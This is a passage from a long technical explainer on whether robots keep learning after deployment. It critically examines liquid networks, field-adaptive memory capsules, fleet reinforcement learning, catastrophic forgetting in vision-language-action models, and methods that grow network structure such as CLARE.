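The MIT News article *“Liquid” machine-learning system adapts to changing conditions* (Ackerman, 2021) described a network that "learns on the job, not just during its training phase". The Next Web's *MIT’s new ‘liquid’ neural network learns on the job* (2021) extended the description to robots. Hasani, Lechner and colleagues introduced the network in *Liquid Time-constant Networks* (2020), and its equations support a narrower claim than the one in these articles.

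A liquid network is a recurrent network whose state x changes continuously:

dx/dt = −[1/τ + f(x, I, t, θ)]·x + f(x, I, t, θ)·A

Here I is the input, and f is a small neural network with weights and biases θ. The equation gives each unit an effective time constant, which determines how quickly its state responds:

τ_sys = τ / (1 + τ·f(x, I, t, θ))

If τ is 1 second and f is 0, the time constant is 1 second. An input that raises f to 1 cuts the time constant to half a second. When f returns to 0, the time constant returns to 1 second.

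Training sets τ, A, the weights and biases in f, and the weights that turn the state into an output. Hasani and colleagues give separate algorithms for training the network and running it, and the running algorithm calculates the next state without changing these parameters. They also prove that the time constant τ_sys always lies between τ/(1 + τW) and τ, where W limits the size of f, so training also fixes the range in which τ_sys can vary.

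Ackerman's statement that the parameters "change over time" is correct for τ_sys but not for τ or the weights. An ordinary recurrent network also responds differently depending on what came before, although the article contrasts liquid networks with ordinary ones by describing the latter's behaviour as mostly fixed after training. In a liquid network, the input also controls how fast each unit responds. This may well be useful, and Hasani and colleagues report better predictions in most of their eleven time-series experiments. Those results aren't evidence that the networks learned anything after training.

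### A memory that grows in the field

Skylark Labs says its Continual Field-Adaptive Models (CFAMs) store new material while the robot works. *Continual Field-Adaptive Models (CFAMs) for Post-Deployment Physical AI* (Singh, Pancholi and colleagues, 2026) describes three components that engineers freeze before deployment. The Sensor module turns sensor data into a 3D description of the scene. The Reasoning module, a vision-language model, divides a task into skills. The Action module fits stored movements to the scene.

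The movements come from "competence capsules". Each capsule contains a code for the situation in which it applies, a recorded movement, the 3D positions of the objects involved, and corrections to the frozen model's perception and action. If a cup has moved since the recording, the Action module finds the shift and rotation that best align the old positions with the new ones, then shifts and rotates the whole movement the same way.

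The software writes a new capsule when the frozen policy's confidence has dropped, the situation lies near the edge of what an existing capsule covers, and the sensors confirm that the movement succeeded. No person labels the event, and no weight changes. The new capsule records a movement that the robot has just managed with an old one, so its benefit is to give the robot a closer starting point next time. The software also merges similar capsules and deletes unused ones. The paper does not cover learning from failures or acquiring entirely new kinds of skill.

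The abstract says that this growth raised "action success" by 13.9 percentage points. That figure is for individual skills, and the other measures in the paper give a different impression:

| What counts as a success | Before growth | After growth |
|---|---|---|
| One skill (mean of five skill families) | 74.0% | 87.9% |
| A whole task (mean of five physical robots) | 65.8% | 68.0% |
| A mission (mean of ten) | 70.3% | 80.5% |

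Whole-task success rose by only 1.8 to 2.4 points on each robot. For the drone and the ground vehicle, which had three runs of 30 trials each, that is about two attempts in 90, and the paper gives no confidence intervals. Oddly, missions, which chain three to six skills, succeed more often than tasks with two to four. Singh and colleagues say the three measures aren't comparable, but they don't report how they scored the missions or how many trials they ran. The paper also gives conflicting accounts of whether they retested the physical robots on the held-out test after growth.

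There is better evidence that stored capsules can change what a frozen network does. On ten tabletop tasks with a physical Franka arm, adding capsules from one demonstration per task raised the success rate of the public π0 model from 53.8% to 70.2%. But people supplied those demonstrations before deployment, so the result doesn't show that the robot can improve by itself. Singh and colleagues also didn't test whether replaying the demonstrations would have worked as well.

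The evidence that the system keeps old skills comes from simulation. After the system had adapted to five environments in turn, its success in the earlier ones had fallen by an average of 0.5 points, compared with 11.4 for LoRA, an adapter trained by gradient descent. A small loss is to be expected because the system writes new material without overwriting weights, although merging and deleting capsules could still lose some of what it learned. The paper does not report how long a write takes or how much memory the capsules use on a robot, so its claim that learning fits on the robot's own computer rests so far only on the design.

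### Is a new capsule a new pathway?

A capsule written last week can affect how a robot grasps a cup today, and deleting it removes that effect. In this sense, the capsule creates a new route from the sight of the cup to the movement. One objection to calling it a new pathway is that engineers built the route in advance. The software converts every scene into a code, looks up nearby capsules and combines their contents by the same formula, however many capsules there are, so adding a capsule changes what the lookup returns.

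The distinction is partly one of notation. The lookup could be written as a network layer with one unit per capsule, in which the situation code acts as the unit's incoming weights and the stored movement as its outgoing weights. Writing a capsule would then add a unit, which is a structural change. As Skylark built the system, though, the capsules sit outside the frozen networks, so it is more accurate to call a capsule a new pathway in the robot's control system than in its neural network. (There is a similar question about language models, where, according to Harrington, Saxena and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning*, the field largely treats continual learning as a problem of managing context.)

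### The reset test

An engineer can test whether an adaptation depends on state or memory by resetting the state or memory and leaving the weights alone. The engineer first saves the state and memory and records several attempts at a task. After the robot has had the experience in question, the engineer repeats the task, restores the saved state and memory, and runs the task again. If the old behaviour returns, the change depended on what the engineer reset. If the new behaviour remains, the cause may be the weights, the surrounding code or a physical change such as a worn joint. Comparing the weight files from before and after the experience will show whether the weights changed.

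If the sandbag is still on the A1's back, φ will produce the loaded estimate again within about half a second of a reset, so the engineer has to hold ẑ at its unloaded value and see whether the robot sags. For LocoFormer, the engineer should clear the stored context just after a fall. If the next attempt is then as poor as the first, the improvement came from the context.

It is also important to restore a normal earlier state rather than disable the component, because removing an input that a policy has learned to rely on can do more harm than undoing the adaptation would. In simulation, RMA without its adaptation module succeeded in 52.1% of episodes, while a policy trained from the start without z succeeded in 62.4%.

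With a CFAM, the engineer should restore a saved copy of the whole memory, because the software may have merged capsules from the lab with newer ones. As a further check, the engineer could copy the grown memory to a second robot with the same weights and hardware, where the new behaviour should also appear. Singh and colleagues say they haven't run each robot with capsule writing turned off, so even the gain of about two points in whole-task success can't be confidently attributed to the capsules the robots wrote.

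## How a robot's weights are changed after delivery

Developers usually change a robot's weights by replacing them. They train a policy, fix its weights, install it, and train a new version when performance drops too far. Behdin, Roice and Mesbahi (2026), in *Position*, call this practice "train-then-fix" and argue against it. They identify it in the best-known successes of reinforcement learning, which makes actions more likely when they lead to a numerical reward. AlphaGo's weights stayed fixed while it beat Lee Sedol at Go, and learned controllers for stratospheric balloons and fusion reactors also ran with fixed weights. Figure's test in 30 homes followed the same pattern.

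Behdin and colleagues think that a deployed system should keep learning if it still receives a trustworthy reward signal and its surroundings are too complex for any policy it could reach to be optimal. Conditions also keep changing, as the system's own actions alter its surroundings, joints wear out, people change their minds about what they want, and situations arise that nobody included in training. If a better policy always exists, an agent that stops learning gives up the chance of finding it.

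Further learning may not find a better policy, and an update can make a policy worse. The evidence that it helps comes mostly from outside robotics. In a simulation by Behdin and colleagues, a policy that keeps learning still works as a pendulum's joint rusts, while a fixed policy fails. Their two commercial examples are Cursor Tab, which suggests code to programmers, and Lyft's system for matching drivers with riders. Cursor Tab goes through a cycle of deployment and data collection every 1.5 to 2 hours, and programmers accepted its suggestions 28% more often after it began learning this way. But a programmer can ignore a bad suggestion, whereas a robot's bad movement may break something or hurt someone.

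Behdin and colleagues discuss several objections, including that periodic retraining is already a form of continual learning. They largely accept this, and say the difference is whether a person or the agent decides when to update. Another objection is that rewards may be missing after delivery. A robot vacuum cleaner can be surrounded by measuring equipment in the factory but gets only occasional feedback in a home. They concede that their argument doesn't apply where no reliable reward exists, which probably excludes many household robots for now.

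The safety objection is harder to answer. Engineers can test a fixed policy at length before release, but a policy that keeps changing may soon differ from the one they tested. Behdin and colleagues reply that fixed policies either degrade or need human intervention, and that both carry risks. But when engineers intervene to update a robot, they can test the new weights and reject them. Behdin and colleagues also recommend continuous monitoring and a fallback policy for when the learner misbehaves. Some of the changes they describe may not require new weights, as the sandbag experiment in the previous section showed.

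### One update in a fleet of 16 robots

*Learning while Deploying* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that updates a whole fleet of robots while they work. The fleet consisted of 16 two-armed G1 robots from the company AgiBot, all running the same VLA, which has the architecture of π0.5. The robots did eight tasks in total. Four robots restocked groceries, which covered four of the tasks: filling flat shelves, correcting misplaced items, stocking a freezer and stocking an open cooler. The other twelve worked in groups of three, brewing Gongfu tea, making fruit juice, mixing cocktails or packing shoes.

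Before the fleet started operating, the policy learned to imitate human demonstrations. It was then trained with reinforcement learning on stored data, which included failed attempts by earlier policies and recordings in which people deliberately explored ways of failing.

In the online stage, a robot attempts its task with the current weights. If a person watching decides it needs help, they take over, and the software stores their corrective movements along with the robot's own. The attempt earns a reward of 1 if it succeeds and 0 otherwise. The robot then uploads the whole episode. A central computer trains on a mixture of these uploads and the older data, and after every 50 training steps it sends the new weights to the fleet. Each robot fetches the latest version between attempts. The published algorithm has no step in which a person approves a version before the robots use it.

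A single reward at the end of a five-minute task says little about which movement helped. The central computer therefore also trains a critic, a network that gives a score Q(s, a) to a sequence of actions a in a situation s. The target for that score is

y = r + γ^H · Quant_τ(V(s′))

Here, r is the reward earned during the sequence, H is its length in steps, and s′ is the situation afterwards. The discount γ, which is at most 1, makes later rewards count for less. V(s′) is the range of scores that the critic gives to actions recorded in situations like s′, and Quant_τ returns the score below which a share τ of them fall. A success at the end of the task raises the scores of the situations just before it, then those before them, and so on back to the first grasp.

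The policy then moves towards actions with high scores while staying close to the original imitation policy π_β:

π*(a | s) ∝ π_β(a | s) · exp(Q(s, a)/λ)

Suppose π_β uses two ways of gripping a teapot equally often, their scores are 0.9 and 0.2, and λ is 0.5. The better grip becomes about four times (e^1.4) as likely as the other, so its probability rises from 50% to about 80%. A grip that π_β almost never uses would stay rare unless its score were very high. The fleet's experience therefore mainly changes how often the policy uses movements it can already make.

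Wang and colleagues attribute part of the improvement to the range of scores, because a plain average can hide rare successes. When they replaced the range with a single estimated value, the score on long tasks fell from 0.91 to 0.78. Their explanation may be incomplete, because τ averaged 0.52 in the stored-data stage, which is close to the median. If three in ten recorded actions lead to success, a score near the median still reflects the seven that don't.

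Online training adjusts the robots' action expert, which is based on a network of about 300 million parameters, and leaves the vision-language model frozen. The critic stays on the central computer. The networks on the robots don't gain or lose any connections.

Each online run lasted four hours, or about 60 hours of robot time in total. The scores after each stage were as follows, with averages for the two groups calculated from the individual tasks:

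| Training so far | Grocery tasks | Long tasks | All eight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation of demonstrations | 0.84 | 0.68 | 0.76 |
| Plus reinforcement learning on stored data | 0.97 | 0.79 | 0.88 |
| Plus four hours of fleet learning | 0.99 | 0.91 | 0.95 |

Only the grocery scores are success rates, although Wang and colleagues describe the 0.95 as an average success rate of 95%. For the long tasks, human evaluators gave each step 1 point for a clean success, half a point for a small flaw or a single retry, and 0 for failure. A robot that completes five of the six steps in a tea task cleanly and fails the last scores 0.83, even if it never serves the tea.

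Training on stored data produced most of the overall gain, 0.12 of the 0.19 points, before the fleet began learning online. Fleet learning mattered more on the long tasks, where it added 0.12 of the 0.23 points. It also shortened those tasks, and the finished policy took 23.75 seconds less on average than the imitation policy. The published comparison doesn't separate the effect of the robots' own practice from that of the human corrections.

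AGIBOT Finch's announcement, *Learning while Deploying* (2026), opens with a kitchen robot that has to cope with an unfamiliar counter and a transparent cocktail shaker. It presents learning across homes and shops as a future possibility. It does not say whether robots already sold to customers upload their experience, or whether an owner could refuse an update.

### Learning without human corrections

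People still had to watch the AgiBot fleet and step in. *Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026) removed this need in a system of up to 96 robots, although people had already supplied demonstrations and corrections for the starting policy. During fleet learning, operators only marked each attempt as a success or failure and put the objects back.

A failed attempt does not show what the robot should have done instead. The system therefore takes up to three seconds of images and joint positions from shortly before the end of a failed attempt and searches the fleet's successful attempts for similar moments. It typically picks the ten closest matches, adds a second of movement on either side, and makes those clips appear more often in training. The clips can come from a different robot than the one that failed. The policy learns to imitate only the successful clips.

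On a phone-packaging task, learning with 96 robots raised success from 79.2% to 98.3%, cutting failures from 25 to 2 in 120 trials per policy. The two robots used in the tests had not collected any of the training data, so the improvement wasn't limited to the machines that had practised. Final success rates on the five tasks ranged from 93.3% to 99.2%. The fleet had practised all five tasks, however, and a person still had to judge the outcome of every training attempt.

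### Who starts a round of practice?

Physical Intelligence's RECAP method works in separate rounds. Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025) used it in *π\*0.6* to train a vision-language-action (VLA) model to make espresso, fold laundry and assemble boxes. The model first learned from tens of thousands of hours of demonstrations on many kinds of robot, then from demonstrations of each task.

In each round, the researchers run the robot, label every attempt with its outcome and sometimes take over to correct a mistake. They then retrain a value function, a network that estimates how far the robot is from finishing, on all the data collected so far. Finally, they retrain the policy using those estimates. The researchers, not the robot, start each round and decide whether to run another.

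The value function is there because the cause of a failure may come long before the failure itself. Physical Intelligence's *π\*0.6* (2025), the company's own account, gives the example of a robot that can't fit the filter holder into an espresso machine because it gripped the holder at a bad angle earlier. RECAP estimates whether an action helped by calculating its advantage:

A = (rewards over the next N steps) + V(later situation) − V(current situation)

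If each step has a reward of −1, V is the negative of the predicted number of steps left, so a robot predicted to need 300 more steps has V = −300. If the prediction is 280 after 50 more steps, the advantage is −50 − 280 + 300 = −30, and the robot has lost the equivalent of 30 steps. If the prediction were 230 instead, the advantage would be +20.

The policy learns from both good and bad actions, with an extra input that labels each one. When the robot is operating, the software sets this input to "good", and the policy produces the kind of action it has learned to associate with that label. This lets the policy learn from failures without learning to repeat them.

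Amin and colleagues report that RECAP more than doubled throughput, the number of successful completions per hour, on some of the hardest tasks and roughly halved the failure rate. A robot can raise throughput by working faster, failing less often or both. The company also reports that the success rate on espresso making more than doubled after the model learned from its own attempts. It ran long demonstrations, including more than two hours of folding unfamiliar laundry in a new home and the assembly of boxes for a chocolate factory. These show that the robot could work for long periods, but a run chosen for display is weaker evidence of reliability than a success rate.

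The results come from the company that developed the model. Wang and colleagues tested their version of RECAP on AgiBot's eight tasks. It scored 0.85, well above imitation alone but below their own method. They trained one policy for all eight tasks, while Physical Intelligence tuned its model to each task separately, so the comparison doesn't show which method is better.

### Learning on a single robot

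A robot can also change its own weights without sending anything to a central computer. The quadrotor in the previous section did this in flight by adjusting a small model of its own motion. AgiBot's central computer adjusts a far larger network, using more experience than a single robot could gather in four hours.

Local learning can respond within a flight and doesn't need a connection. It suits changes that affect one machine, such as a worn motor or a new payload, because sending one drone's correction to a differently loaded drone could make the second fly worse. But robots delivered with identical weights can end up with different ones, and a safety test on one then no longer covers the others. Updating weights can also be wasteful when conditions come and go. A drone that refits its model to a strong wind has to refit it when the wind drops, and again when it returns. A controller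 that infers the wind from the drone's recent movements can reuse what it learned before without changing its policy's weights.

Marketing terms can leave it unclear how a robot's weights change. Unitree, which makes the A1 and Go2 robots, uses "self-evolving" for a loop in which AI agents write and test control code. If the agents write training code, running it can produce new weights, but the network is still not rewiring itself. 1X, which makes humanoid robots for the home, uses "self-learning", which could describe a robot that updates its own weights, a fleet like AgiBot's, or a company that periodically retrains a policy on recordings from its robots. The term alone doesn't specify which weights change, where the training happens or who starts it.

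### Why new training can erase old skills

Any weight update, local or central, can damage abilities that nobody meant to change. This is called catastrophic forgetting, and it can happen even in the two-input network. In one example, a1 and v1 start at 1 and the other weights at 0, so the robot reaches for any cup in view. An instruction of 1 means "leave it alone", and the network is then fine-tuned only on cases where the cup is in view and the instruction is 1, so the correct output is always 0.

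If the steps are small, training brings a1 to 0.5, b1 to −0.5 and v1 to about 0.71. When the instruction is on, the two inputs cancel out and the robot leaves the cup alone, as intended. But when the instruction is off, the output is 0.71 × 0.5, or about 0.35, instead of 1. The robot has partly lost its old skill, although none of the new examples trained it to stop reaching for cups in general.

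The same wiring can support both behaviours, as shown earlier with b1 at −1. The usual way to reach such weights is replay, which mixes some old examples into the new training data. When training on the new examples lowers a1 too far, training on the old ones raises it again.

### Do large robot models resist forgetting?

Three studies from 2026 seem to disagree about how much VLAs forget when they are trained on new tasks. *Pretrained Vision-Language-Action Models are Surprisingly Resistant to Forgetting in Continual Learning* reports that large pretrained models barely forget. Zhu, Hong and colleagues, in *Can Vision-Language-Action Models Learn from Real-World Data Continually without Forgetting?*, report that the same kind of model forgets most of what it learned. Hu, Shim and colleagues, in *Simple Recipe Works*, report that training on one task after another causes almost no forgetting,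 even without old data.

In the first study, researchers trained π0 and GR00T N1.5 on demonstrations from sequences of ten simulated LIBERO tasks. When they replayed 1,000 samples from each old task, about 20% of the data, π0 improved on old tasks by an average of 1.6 percentage points and GR00T lost 2.7. Smaller policies trained from scratch lost between 12.7 and 24.5 points with the same replay. With only 2% of the data, the large models lost about 10 to 20 points and the small ones 40 to 50. Pretraining therefore reduced the amount of old data needed to limit forgetting. The large models still depended on replay, and lost 56 to 76 points without it.

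Zhu and colleagues worked with physical robot arms and π0.5. They collected demonstrations of ten tasks, such as stacking bowls, hanging up a cup and folding a T-shirt. They trained the model without replay on two sequences of five tasks, one for a single arm and one for two arms. After the last task, the average scores were 31.4 and 38.3 out of 100. With replay, both were 97.2. The scores give partial credit for completed steps, so they aren't success rates.

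Replay also worked on the full sequence of ten, which alternated between one-armed and two-armed tasks, but it needed adjusting. Learning a one-armed task tended to suppress the movements of the idle arm, so Zhu and colleagues replayed more old data and drew two-armed examples twice as often as one-armed ones. With these changes, performance on earlier tasks fell by an average of 2.7 points.

The two studies measure forgetting differently. *Pretrained Vision-Language-Action Models* averages the loss over every later stage of training, while Zhu and colleagues look at the loss after the final task. If a skill falls from 90 to 60 after the next task and to 30 after the one after that, the first measure gives a loss of 45 points and the second gives 60. The figures in this table are therefore only roughly comparable:

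| Study | Setting | Points lost in plain supervised training | Points lost with protection |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Pretrained Vision-Language-Action Models* | π0 and GR00T N1.5, simulation | 56 to 76 | −7 to 8, with replay |
| Zhu and colleagues | π0.5, physical arms | 81 (one arm), 69 (two arms) | −1.5 and −1.9, with replay |
| Hu and colleagues | OpenVLA-OFT, simulation | 79 | 0.3, with reinforcement learning and an adapter |

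All three found severe forgetting when they trained on new demonstrations without protecting against it. Zhu and colleagues conclude that forgetting is worse in the real world than simulations had suggested, but the losses in the third column don't support that. Their other criticisms of simulated tests are stronger. The tasks in LIBERO resemble one another, and some models may have seen the benchmark in pretraining. Researchers have also scaled the robot's actions using statistics from the whole sequence of tasks, including those the model hasn't reached yet. A robot in use wouldn't have those statistics in advance.

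### Is replay necessary?

The remaining disagreement concerns Hu and colleagues' method, which uses no old data. It trains a LoRA adapter, which leaves a large table of weights W₀ frozen and adds a correction made from two much smaller tables:

W = W₀ + BA

If W₀ has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it contains about 16.8 million weights. With a rank of 32, B and A together contain about 262,000, or 1.6% as many. The adapter changes no connections in W₀, and engineers can merge BA into W₀ after training, so the finished network has the same layout as before.

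The adapter alone doesn't prevent forgetting. When Hu and colleagues kept the large model but used supervised training instead of reinforcement learning, it lost 78.7 points. With reinforcement learning but no adapter, the loss was 40.9 points. With both the adapter and reinforcement learning, the average loss was at most 1 point on each of three LIBERO benchmarks.

The proposed explanation is that supervised training can push the policy towards actions it would almost never have chosen, while reinforcement learning only changes the odds among actions the policy already tries, which keeps the new policy closer to the old one. The adapter's small size doesn't seem to fully explain why it helps. A rank-512 adapter lost only 0.6 points, even though its changes were, on average, about as complex as those from training all the weights. Training all the weights changed the layers much less evenly,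 which may be how it overwrote older skills.

Unlike replay, this method requires a reward for each of the robot's attempts. Hu and colleagues mention 50,000 training attempts, which at one minute each would take more than 800 hours of robot time, not counting the time to reset the scene. They also started with a model that already had success rates between about 56% and 83%. Their results show that a simulated robot can improve existing skills in sequence without losing others, but not that it could learn an entirely new skill this way.

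For a maker that keeps its old training data, replay is the better-tested option and needs little data. Zhu and colleagues found no average loss on one-armed tasks with a store equal to 2% of one task's recordings, and a loss of about 9 points with 0.2%. The problem is harder when a robot learns from private experience that its maker can't keep.

A network whose performance on a task has fallen may still retain some of what it learned. *Pretrained Vision-Language-Action Models* retrained π0 on tasks it seemed to have forgotten, and π0 regained its best performance in about 6% to 11% of the original training steps. On three of the four benchmarks, a small policy that had been trained from scratch needed more steps to relearn the tasks than it had needed the first time. The paper also swapped parts between versions of π0 saved before and after training on a new task. Performance on the old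 task fell more with the newer vision-language model than with the newer action module.

That result suggests that freezing the vision-language model during fleet learning, as AgiBot did, should limit forgetting as well as save computation. Mixing older data into the fleet's training, a form of replay, should also help. But Wang and colleagues scored the updated policy only on the eight tasks that the fleet was practising, so the scores would not show whether four hours of practice with tea and groceries had made the robots worse at other tasks.

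## Networks that add and remove their own connections

Freezing all of a network's weights protects its old skills but prevents it from learning new ones. One solution is to keep the old weights frozen and add units and connections for the new task. This is still unusual. Kong and Sutton (2026), in *Plasticity of Growing and Elastic Neural Networks in Online Continual Learning*, describe keeping the structure fixed throughout learning as standard practice for modern networks.

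Researchers have worked on alternatives to fixed wiring since at least 1990. Cascade-correlation, a method from that year, starts with inputs connected directly to outputs and adds hidden units one at a time until the network performs well enough. In this and later methods, a program changes the wiring according to a rule. The methods differ in what triggers a change and in how much the designers decide beforehand.

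### The main kinds of structural change

NEAT (neuroevolution of augmenting topologies), a 2002 method, evolves a network's wiring. The program starts with a population of very small networks, scores each one on a task, and builds the next generation from the best. Random mutations add units and connections, and the scores determine which changes survive. The designers choose the inputs, the outputs, the kinds of mutation and the scoring formula. Each network's wiring stays fixed while it runs, so a robot with an evolved controller wouldn't rewire itself in use.

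In *Self-Motivated Growing Neural Network for Adaptive Architecture via Local Structural Plasticity*, Jia and Zhou (2025) ran an adapted version of NEAT with 50 networks over 40 generations. It found nearly perfect controllers for balancing a pole on a simulated cart, but did not consistently find good ones for landing a simulated spacecraft.

A progressive network adds a column, a whole new stack of layers, for each task. A signal from outside the network has to trigger this by marking the start of the task. The designers usually fix the size of a column. The program freezes the old columns, which protects old skills completely, and the new column can read their activations through sideways connections. The network grows with every task. If every column reads all the earlier ones, ten columns need 45 sets of sideways connections and twenty need 190.

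Wang, Chen and Dong (2022), in *A Dirichlet Process Mixture of Robust Task Models*, criticise earlier expansion methods for this kind of growth and for relying on a signal that the task has changed. Their program keeps a collection of task models and calculates whether new data belong to one of them. Before it looks at the data for task number t, the probabilities are

P(existing model l) = n_l / (t − 1 + ξ), P(new model) = ξ / (t − 1 + ξ)

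where n_l is the number of earlier tasks assigned to model l and ξ is a constant that the designers choose. Suppose that ξ is 1, six earlier tasks used one model and four used another. The probabilities are 6/11, 4/11 and, for a new model, 1/11. The program multiplies each by how well that model predicts the new data. A new model therefore has to fit more than six times as well as the first model and more than four times as well as the second to come out ahead. Wang, Chen and Dong tested the method on simulated navigation and locomotion.

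Dynamic sparse training changes which connections a network has while keeping their number roughly constant. Lillo and Cheney (2026) describe it in *On the Stability of Growth in Structural Plasticity* as pruning and regrowth within a fixed budget. At intervals the designers set, the program removes some connections, often those with weights near zero, and adds others elsewhere.

A program can choose which connection to add by calculating the gradient each missing connection would have if it existed with a weight of zero. Suppose that in the two-input network a1 and v1 are 1, v2 is 0, and nothing connects the instruction to either hidden unit. A cup is in view and the instruction means "leave it alone", but the output is 1 instead of 0. The gradient for the missing connection to the first hidden unit is the error times v1 times i, which is 1. The gradient for the missing connection to the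 second is 0, because that unit has no effect on the output. The program adds the first connection, and gradient descent then makes its weight negative, so the instruction begins to lower the output toward 0.

A program can also add a unit by splitting an existing one. If a hidden unit has an outgoing weight of 1, two copies with outgoing weights of 0.5 each produce the same output, and later training can make the copies different. *FlowGenesis* (Kazanskii, 2026) splits units whose average activation keeps changing strongly from one batch of training examples to the next, and removes units whose activation is steady and low. The designer sets the thresholds, the time between checks, and the minimum and maximum number of units.

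### CLARE's rule for adding an adapter

CLARE (Continual Learning via Adapter Routing and Expansion) changes the structure of a vision-language-action model. Römer, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested it in simulation and on a physical robot arm.

For each new task, people first collect demonstrations. The program then decides which of a chosen set of layers should get a new adapter. If x is the list of activations entering a layer, the adapter calculates

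A(x) = W_up · ReLU(W_down · x)

and the layer's new output is the old output plus the adapter's:

M(x) = M_pre(x) + A(x)

With a width of 512 and a rank of 16, W_down and W_up each have 16 × 512 = 8,192 weights, for a total of 16,384. Each adapter changes the network's structure by adding 16 units, each with 512 incoming and 512 outgoing connections. Training changes only the new adapters, while the original model and all earlier adapters stay frozen.

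To judge how unfamiliar a task is, CLARE uses small networks called discriminators. Each one learns to reproduce the activations that one earlier task caused at one layer. Its error on an input is the distance between the activations and its reproduction of them:

e_j(x) = ‖x − D_j(x)‖

A discriminator usually makes small errors on familiar activations and larger ones on unfamiliar activations. Some are more accurate than others even on their own tasks, so the program compares each error with that discriminator's usual errors, whose mean is μ_j and standard deviation σ_j:

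z_j = average over the new data of (e_j(x) − μ_j) / σ_j

The layer gets a new adapter only if z_j is above a threshold γ for every earlier task j.

In a hypothetical example, γ is 2 and the robot has learned two tasks. The error means are 0.20 and 0.30, and the standard deviations are 0.05 and 0.10. On a new task, the average errors are 0.35 and 0.60, so the scores are (0.35 − 0.20)/0.05 = 3 and (0.60 − 0.30)/0.10 = 3. Both scores are above γ, so the program adds an adapter.

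If the second error is 0.40 instead, its score is (0.40 − 0.30)/0.10 = 1, which is low enough for that discriminator to classify the new task as familiar, so the layer reuses an existing adapter. It reuses the first task's adapter, even though the second task has the lower score, because the program uses the normalised scores to decide whether to add an adapter but chooses which one to reuse by the smallest raw error, and 0.35 is less than 0.40.

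The network grows with every task, even one that resembles earlier tasks. For each task, the program adds a discriminator to every expandable layer. On the first task, it also adds an adapter to each of these layers. On later tasks, if no layer passes the threshold, it still adds an adapter to the first expandable layer, because Römer and colleagues found that each task needs at least some new weights.

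While the robot is working, nobody tells it which task it is doing. At each expandable layer, every discriminator reconstructs the current activations, and the software switches on the adapter linked to the discriminator with the smallest error. The path from camera to movement can therefore change from moment to moment, but the network's connections change only when people supply a new task and train it. Training took about an hour per simulated task and five hours per physical task on a single graphics processor.

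### What CLARE achieved

The simulated tests used a policy with about 200 million parameters, already trained on 90 short tasks from the LIBERO benchmark. Römer and colleagues then taught it ten more tasks in sequence from each of three LIBERO collections, with 50 human demonstrations per task. After each stage, they tested the policy 100 times on each task learned so far.

For the physical tests, they used an FR3 arm and a policy trained on 3,000 demonstrations of other tasks. The arm learned to put a bowl on a plate, stack a bowl on three others, put a half-kilogram moka pot on a stove, close a stiff drawer, and put a Lego block in the drawer before closing it. The table gives the average success rate over the whole sequence, with the average number of points lost on earlier tasks in brackets:

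| Test | Plain fine-tuning | Replay | CLARE |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIBERO-Long | 22.4% (74.7) | 60.5% (22.7) | 75.1% (1.9) |
| LIBERO-Goal | 26.7% (95.3) | 76.0% (25.1) | 89.3% (0.3) |
| LIBERO-Spatial | 27.7% (94.6) | 77.6% (20.9) | 87.4% (0.9) |
| Physical arm | 23.8% (80.0) | 51.1% (17.1) | 63.3% (−2.9) |

CLARE was slightly worse than plain fine-tuning at learning each new task but much better at keeping the old ones. It also retained its skills over a sequence of 40 simulated tasks, while replay lost 23 points.

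Replay did worse here than in the studies of much larger pretrained models described earlier, where it nearly eliminated forgetting. CLARE may therefore have a smaller advantage over replay on those models, but Römer and colleagues didn't test it on them. CLARE's more certain advantage is that it needs no old data.

The physical results come from only ten attempts per task at each stage. At the end of the sequence, CLARE succeeded nine times each with the bowl and the drawer, six times at stacking, five with the Lego block and three with the moka pot. Success with the moka pot went from two in ten just after training to five, then back to three, without further training of that task's adapters. The rise may be chance, or the software may have switched to other adapters. The negative loss in the table is best read as no measurable forgetting, not as improvement in old skills.

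Less evidence supports the rule for when to add an adapter. Based on the paper's settings, Römer and colleagues appear to have used a threshold of 2.5 in simulation but 0 on the physical arm. They explain that a threshold of 0 adds an adapter to every expandable layer for every task. If the arm did use 0, the physical tests show that the adapters and the routing work, but not that the program can detect when a layer needs a new adapter. The LIBERO-Long result in the table is also identical to one they report for a threshold of 0.

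They tested the rule more directly on a policy with a different layout. Raising the threshold from 0 to 20 reduced the number of adapters added over ten tasks from 60 to 16. The policy learned new tasks slightly less well but still forgot almost nothing. Sixty adapters over ten tasks implies six expandable layers. The program has to add six adapters for the first task and at least one for each of the other nine, a minimum of 15, so at a threshold of 20 it added only one more than the designers required. The experiment shows that a few adapters can be enough, but provides little evidence of how well the scores identify the layers that need them.

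The designers' choice of which layers to give adapters mattered more than the threshold. On LIBERO-Long, the average success rate was 75.1% with adapters placed where camera images, instructions and joint readings enter the main network, and 41.8% with adapters in the layers that produce the movements.

Römer and colleagues report that the model's parameter count grows by about 2% per task. On the physical arm, the additions lengthened each calculation by less than 3 milliseconds. CLARE has no step that removes adapters, so if each task added 2% of the original size, the model would double in size after 50 tasks. Unlike ordinary LoRA adapters, CLARE's adapters can't be merged into the old weights, because the software has to be able to switch between them.

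### Growth during reinforcement learning

Earlier research used growth to address a different problem. After long training, a network can lose the ability to learn anything new, which researchers call loss of plasticity. One cause is dormant units, which output zero for every input. A ReLU unit in this state has a gradient of zero, so gradient descent can't change its incoming weights.

Liu, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2024), in *Neuroplastic Expansion in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, start with about a quarter of the connections in a network of preset size. At regular intervals, the program adds the missing connections with the largest gradients and removes some dormant units, which can return later. The number of connections added at time t is proportional to

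½ · (1 + cos(πt / T_end))

This is 1 at the start, 0.5 halfway through and 0 at T_end, so the designers decide both when growth stops and how large the network can become. The program determines which connections to add and in what order.

The method did better than several alternatives on four of five simulated bodies that had to hop, walk or run. It also made training less stable. In some runs, a two-legged runner learned to get up after a fall but could no longer do so late in training. Liu and colleagues dealt with this by using a form of replay, in which the agent relearned from its early experience when growth slowed.

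Much of the benefit came from growing the critic, the network that scores actions during training. Performance fell sharply when Liu and colleagues let only the policy grow, and fell less when they let only the critic grow. A robot needs only the policy once training ends, so it would not carry the network whose growth helped most.

In *A Forget-and-Grow Strategy for Deep Reinforcement Learning Scaling in Continuous Control* (2025), the critic gains a block of two 512-unit layers at every expansion step and returns to its starting depth whenever the program resets the network. *Growing with Experience* (2025) enlarges the policy by adding units that initially leave the network's output unchanged. It reports that the larger networks then solved previously impossible tasks.

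### Rewiring while the agent acts

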